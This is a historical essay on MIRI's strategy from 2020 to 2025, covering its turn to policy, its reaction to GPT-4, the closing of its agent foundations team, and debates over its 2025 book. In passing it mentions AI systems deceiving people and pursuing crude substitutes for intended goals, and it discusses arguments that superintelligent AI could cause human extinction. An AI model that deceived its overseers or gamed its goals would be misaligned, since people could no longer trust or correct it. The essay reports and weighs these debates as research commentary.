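After admitting in December 2020 that its main research programme had largely failed, MIRI went about two years without a settled strategy. Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive in 2023, described this period in MIRI's January 2024 strategy update. The institute looked for better plans, talked with other people working on extreme risks from AI, and wrote up many of its background views. It kept the agent foundations team at the same size. MIRI (2024) said that it had begun to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. Its yearly spending fell from a peak in 2020 to a low of $5.4 million in 2022.

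MIRI still started some new research. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa recalled working there from September 2022 with Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett, and two more researchers joined around January. But MIRI also helped set up a shared office for organisations such as Redwood Research, which does experimental safety work. It often told researchers and engineers to apply to Redwood if they did not suit MIRI's own "far more unusual and constrained research niches".

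In its writing from these years, MIRI said that people had made little progress on alignment compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI". It also thought that most of the field was working on topics that had little to do with the core difficulties, or was assuming those difficulties away, and it did not conclude that the experimenters had chosen better problems.

Yudkowsky also still doubted that larger networks would be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human breadth of ability. In one conversation from this period, he said he had specific ideas about how to reach AGI, and that they involved more than stacking additional layers. He therefore rejected an estimate of the necessary computation that combined the size of the human brain with past scaling laws.

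### Yudkowsky on GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In interviews that spring, including Lex Fridman's podcast episode *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, Yudkowsky said the model had gone somewhat further than he had expected its method to lead. He told Fridman that this was "not quite how I expected it to play out". He had expected researchers to find something like the transformer, stack up its layers, and then make a separate, final discovery. Instead, GPT-4 seemed to him to be right at the threshold, "neither here nor there".

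This is the clearest admission by one of MIRI's leaders that scale had achieved more than he expected. It also fits his earlier habit of measuring the distance to human-level AI by the number of insights still needed. If each big step needs a new idea, an existing design should stall until someone has one, but GPT-4 got past the point where he expected that to happen. He was correcting a forecast, though, and not discussing whether MIRI should have done different research.

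### The strategy update of January 2024

In his update, Bourgon announced that MIRI now put policy and communications ahead of research. The institute wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, because it no longer expected alignment researchers to finish in time. One reason he gave was that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "were more impressive than some of us expected". MIRI already thought AGI might come soon, but the new models persuaded some of its staff that developers might be able to build a system capable of destroying the world with few or no further algorithmic advances.

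That last possibility is close to the strong form of the scaling hypothesis. In 2017 MIRI had reduced its estimate of how many breakthroughs remained, and now some of its people thought the number could be zero. The LessWrong writer orthonormal publicly reached the same conclusion in summer 2020, after GPT-3. Bourgon did not say who at MIRI had changed their minds or by how much, so others there may have reached it just as early. But by MIRI's own account, part of the change came in 2023, three years after the evidence became public.

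MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023 about when AGI would arrive, using a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years, or around 2032. Most answered less than ten years, but one answer of 52 pulled the mean up to 14.6. In April 2017 the research staff had still thought there was a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive before 2035. The comparison is only rough, because the staff had changed and the two questions were not identical.

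Lisa Thiergart, who managed the research programme, disagreed with the new order of priorities in a footnote. She accepted that MIRI could help with a short push for regulation, but thought that in the medium to long term research was what MIRI did better than others, and she wanted it to "increase empirical research staff". She thought public communication based on philosophical arguments was less urgently needed than technical arguments, ideally grounded in experiments, that would persuade government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers in AI laboratories. She expected more from influencing laboratories and building a scientific consensus than from regulation over the next one to three years. She also suggested using MIRI's experience of agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards.

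Her dissent concerned what MIRI should do next rather than what had gone wrong before. But it shows that a senior manager considered the shortage of experimental researchers a weakness in 2024, seven years after Open Philanthropy's doubts and MIRI's own attempt to recruit people with machine-learning experience. The institute partly took her advice. Harlan Stewart, who revived MIRI's newsletter that year, announced a team for the technical side of AI regulation, initially made up of Thiergart and Barnett. They planned to expand the team to between five and eight people and study questions such as the limits of existing safety policies. The announced work did not include training models.

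### The end of the agent foundations team

In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced rapidly, they had become increasingly pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results in time and had turned to other priorities. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group with its own restricted funds and MIRI as only its legal and financial host, but decided it was best to part ways. They praised the team for "stellar work" on one of the most important problems facing humanity.

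They said there was too little time, which had been a risk for the mathematical research since 2014. Nobody at MIRI announced that the theorems were wrong or that the questions were confused. Deep learning had also progressed rapidly, and Open Philanthropy's advisors had thought the work least likely to help in that case.

MIRI (2024) also posted the newsletter on LessWrong, where a reader found the decision inconsistent with the new strategy. The reader argued that the purpose of pausing AI development is to make use of the extra time, so MIRI should want to support research on the problems that people would need to solve during a pause. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. He thought it was good that the agent-foundations work existed, but said MIRI's leaders lacked "enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations" to keep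 supporting it themselves. He explained why the leaders did not make the team a priority, but not why they declined to host it with outside funding. MIRI's finances do not seem to have forced the decision, since at the end of 2024 it projected reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years.

One supporter of the team drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking with its members. The supporter came to think that the researchers would be better off in their own organisation, where they could raise money and set their agendas without depending on leaders who had lost hope in their work. A new group called AFFINE applied for funding on behalf of several former members but received relatively little, and individual researchers were still mostly applying separately.

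Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote that August in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of work for a little over a month. Discussions about the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, followed by grant applications and job searches. He did not intend to retrain as an experimental researcher. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him to keep doing roughly what he had been doing.

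Demski mainly studied when an agent that can modify itself will preserve desirable properties, especially those that keep it safe. This continued the 2014 agenda's work on Vingean reflection. He also wanted to work on using modern AI to speed up safety research.

Demski was more critical of secrecy and said his time at MIRI had left him somewhat burned out on highly secret research. There had always been an idea that if the researchers found something good enough, "something would happen", but it was unclear to him what. He also thought that secret research was significantly slower because it lacked the feedback that public research receives, though some people at MIRI disagreed. Soares had expected MIRI to lose outside feedback under the privacy policy and still judged the policy worthwhile. Demski's experience suggests that the loss was larger than the gain, although he offered this as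 an impression and much of his own team's work was public.

By the end of 2024 MIRI had extended its pessimism beyond its own research. It wrote that technical research on safe AI, "both at MIRI and in the larger field", had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. This may be true, but it makes MIRI's own choices harder to assess, because if every approach was too slow, the failure of one doesn't show that another would have done better.

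A year later, MIRI (2025) wrote that its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 had been technical research on how to build such systems without catastrophe. That description merges the community-building years, the mathematics of 2013 and the engineering-heavy programme of 2017. MIRI still supported "a small amount" of its own alignment research.

### Collier's review and the replies

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that any group that builds superintelligent AI with methods like today's will cause human extinction. The book is about trained networks, and one of its main ideas is that developers grow these systems instead of crafting them. Clara Collier reviewed it for the magazine Asterisk in *More Was Possible* and objected that "nothing about the core MIRI story has changed". She wrote that in 2008 Yudkowsky had imagined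 hand-programmed systems, and that he had been sceptical of neural networks for years, as had most AI researchers. He later admitted that this was a mistake. But Collier argued that the design of AI systems, their training and the requirements for progress had all turned out differently from what he had imagined, and his conclusions were the same.

Collier objects more specifically to the idea of growing AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that because nobody writes a network's values into it by hand, its values will probably be strange. But Yudkowsky had already predicted strange values in 2006, when he assumed that people would write the programs. If he would expect disaster in either case, she argues, the new technology does little to support his conclusion. The technology might even count against that conclusion, since the most capable systems learn from text that people wrote and that expresses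 human values. She also points out that AI has improved along fairly predictable scaling laws. Yudkowsky had once expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's in almost no time, but it spent years in between.

Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, answered her in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He agreed that the danger does not depend on any particular architecture but did not see this as a problem. He said the book discusses language models because readers know them, because they show how little anyone understands about what happens inside an AI system, and because it is useful to know which tools developers have for controlling them. He also denied that Yudkowsky had ever been optimistic about writing human values into a machine by hand.

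As an example of something that had changed, Harms cited Yudkowsky's older argument that human values are fragile, so that an AI that cared about love, happiness and novelty but not about freedom might still create a terrible future. A few days earlier, Yudkowsky had told him that the book did not rely much on this argument, because current methods were too crude to bring an AI's values that close to human ones. He now expected training to produce a system whose goals looked partly right on the training examples, but whose strongest preferences in other situations were very different from what its designers had hoped. This revision responds to how networks learn, and it resembles the problem Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. Collier was therefore wrong that nothing had changed, although the conclusion remained the same.

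In the comments, Collier withdrew her most extreme wording about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. She still thought the argument depended on a sharp break between the first dangerous system and earlier ones. Without such a break, researchers could learn from weaker systems and might succeed, which would refute a claim of certain failure. Harms conceded that the book did not prove that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, but he considered the danger great enough to justify action, which is a much easier position to defend.

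Yudkowsky and Soares address the same question in the online supplement to their book. In *More Was Possible*, a LessWrong discussion of the review, Vaniver (2025) argued that Yudkowsky and Soares expect rapid self-improvement but do not need it for their argument, and another reader quoted the supplement in support. According to the passage, the argument requires only that AI systems "keep on getting better and better at predicting and steering the world" until they surpass people, and it doesn't matter much how long this takes.

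Scaling results now have an obvious place in MIRI's argument, because they are some of the best evidence that AI systems will keep getting better. One reader of Harms's post replied that people already had good reasons decades ago to expect superhuman machines, because the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible and has limitations that machines need not share. This is a fair defence of the long-term prediction, but the reader agreed that current systems are highly relevant to how soon such machines will arrive. The book's fictional disaster begins with a company discovering a new scaling law, although Harms said that the argument did not depend on this detail.

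### Sabien's defence of MIRI's research

MIRI's critics and staff continued the argument under the fundraising post at the end of 2025. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee who stressed that he was giving his own opinion, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time". He wrote that it had produced a great deal of good research and that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency elsewhere in AI. He also thought a larger research push had been the right bet, even though it produced essentially nothing. He dated this push to 2020 and 2021, so it isn't clear whether he meant the programme that began in 2017 or a later project.

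A critic in the MIRI (2025) thread quoted Collier and asked when and why Yudkowsky had changed his mind about neural networks. The critic also described Facebook exchanges with Yudkowsky and Bensinger from around 2016 to 2018. In January 2026, the critic looked up the old comments and added a correction, acknowledging having misremembered important details and asking readers to treat the recollections as unreliable, so they are not evidence of what Yudkowsky believed in those years. The question was still reasonable, because the critic had searched for a public explanation of the change and found none.

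Sabien replied that the argument had never depended on whether AGI was built with neural networks or hand-written symbolic systems. He said Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how people would build AGI. Some of Yudkowsky's guesses about methods had been wrong, but what mattered was how powerful a system was and how precisely anyone could determine its goals. Sabien compared this to playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any person. Anybody can predict that Stockfish will win without knowing which moves it will make. He added that neural networks made the situation worse, because MIRI had thought alignment would be hard even for a machine whose every part people understood, and developers were now building machines they did not understand.

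This is a coherent defence of the argument about risk. If a conclusion holds for carefully designed systems and holds more strongly for opaque ones, a mistaken guess about which kind will come first does not undermine it. Another commenter objected that MIRI claims not only that safe AI is difficult but that building superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone, and that such confidence requires knowing something about how future machines actually work. Sabien answered that MIRI had correctly predicted several kinds of misbehaviour now seen in AI systems, such as deception and the pursuit of crude substitutes for the intended goal. These examples support the claim that alignment is difficult, but they are much weaker evidence that extinction is nearly certain.

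His answer is a much weaker defense of MIRI's choice of research. A person can predict that Stockfish will win without knowing its moves, but stopping it requires knowing what it is likely to do and how long the game will last. MIRI was trying to prevent the outcome it predicted, so it had to judge which kinds of systems its theory would apply to and whether the theory would be ready before those systems were.

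Sabien wrote that, in Yudkowsky's view, the architecture does not matter to the outcome "except insofar as some particular architecture might make reliable alignment possible at all". MIRI built its largest research programme, the search for an alternative to gradient descent, on that exception. The daily work of MIRI's researchers therefore depended on the choice between kinds of AI, even if the argument that AI was dangerous never did.

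The "slam dunk" judgement is easier to accept for the years up to the end of 2017 than for later ones. Until then there was little published evidence that could have given MIRI a reason to do something else, and logical induction was a substantial result. But the team stayed at MIRI until 2024, and Sabien did not distinguish the early years from the later ones. He also gave no examples of how people who train models had used the team's ideas. Influencing discussions of agency is an achievement for research that aimed at clearer thinking, but it doesn't show that the ideas helped make any system safer.

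MIRI did not say in any statement it published from 2021 to 2025 that its research orientation had made it miss or undervalue scaling. Its leaders admitted to wrong forecasts, slow research and disappointing results, but treated them as separate matters. When a prospective donor asked what MIRI's past projects showed about its future ones, Sabien offered a few lessons, including that projects need somebody with a clear and ambitious vision and that small, clear projects succeed more often than large, vague ones. He did not suggest that MIRI should have had more people who trained models. Thiergart came closest to saying this, but her proposal was about the future.

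### Retrospectives by other people

Outsiders looking back at MIRI often argue about a different mistake. Under *What Just Happened*, a retrospective of AI alignment on LessWrong, one commenter complained that MIRI had planned for years to have a small team build a self-improving AI of its own. Another asked for evidence that this was still the plan in 2016. The second commenter also argued that the plan "failed gracefully" because its first step was to solve agent foundations, so a team that couldn't complete the mathematics would never build anything dangerous.

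This is a good point in favour of starting with theory, and it also applies to the private programme, which MIRI stopped when its leaders lost confidence in it. But a project that fails without causing a disaster can still use up years of work by people who might have done something more useful. It is harder to tell whether they would have, and the comment doesn't address that.

A LessWrong commenter who had worked on and off around machine learning since the 1990s thought that MIRI, in its papers of the 2010s, made an old mistake shared by many brilliant scientists by assuming that people can make the inner workings of intelligence mostly readable. The commenter wrote that people who work with sound or images quickly give up this assumption, because their data is obviously a huge array of numbers and the transformations that work on it are impossible to read. In the commenter's view, MIRI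 began to develop much of its practical feel for real AI systems only with the earliest GPT models. The commenter also credited MIRI with proving that some approaches could never work.

Another reader objected to a comparison with Cyc, a long-running attempt to build AI from hand-written facts and rules. The reader argued that Yudkowsky had criticised that approach for many years, and that his hope for an elegant mathematical theory, if it was a mistake, was a different one. The objection is correct about Yudkowsky, whose 2008 post criticised hand-written logic at least as harshly as neural networks. But it does not answer the broader criticism, because someone who expects a neat theory of intelligence has less reason to study systems that improve without one.
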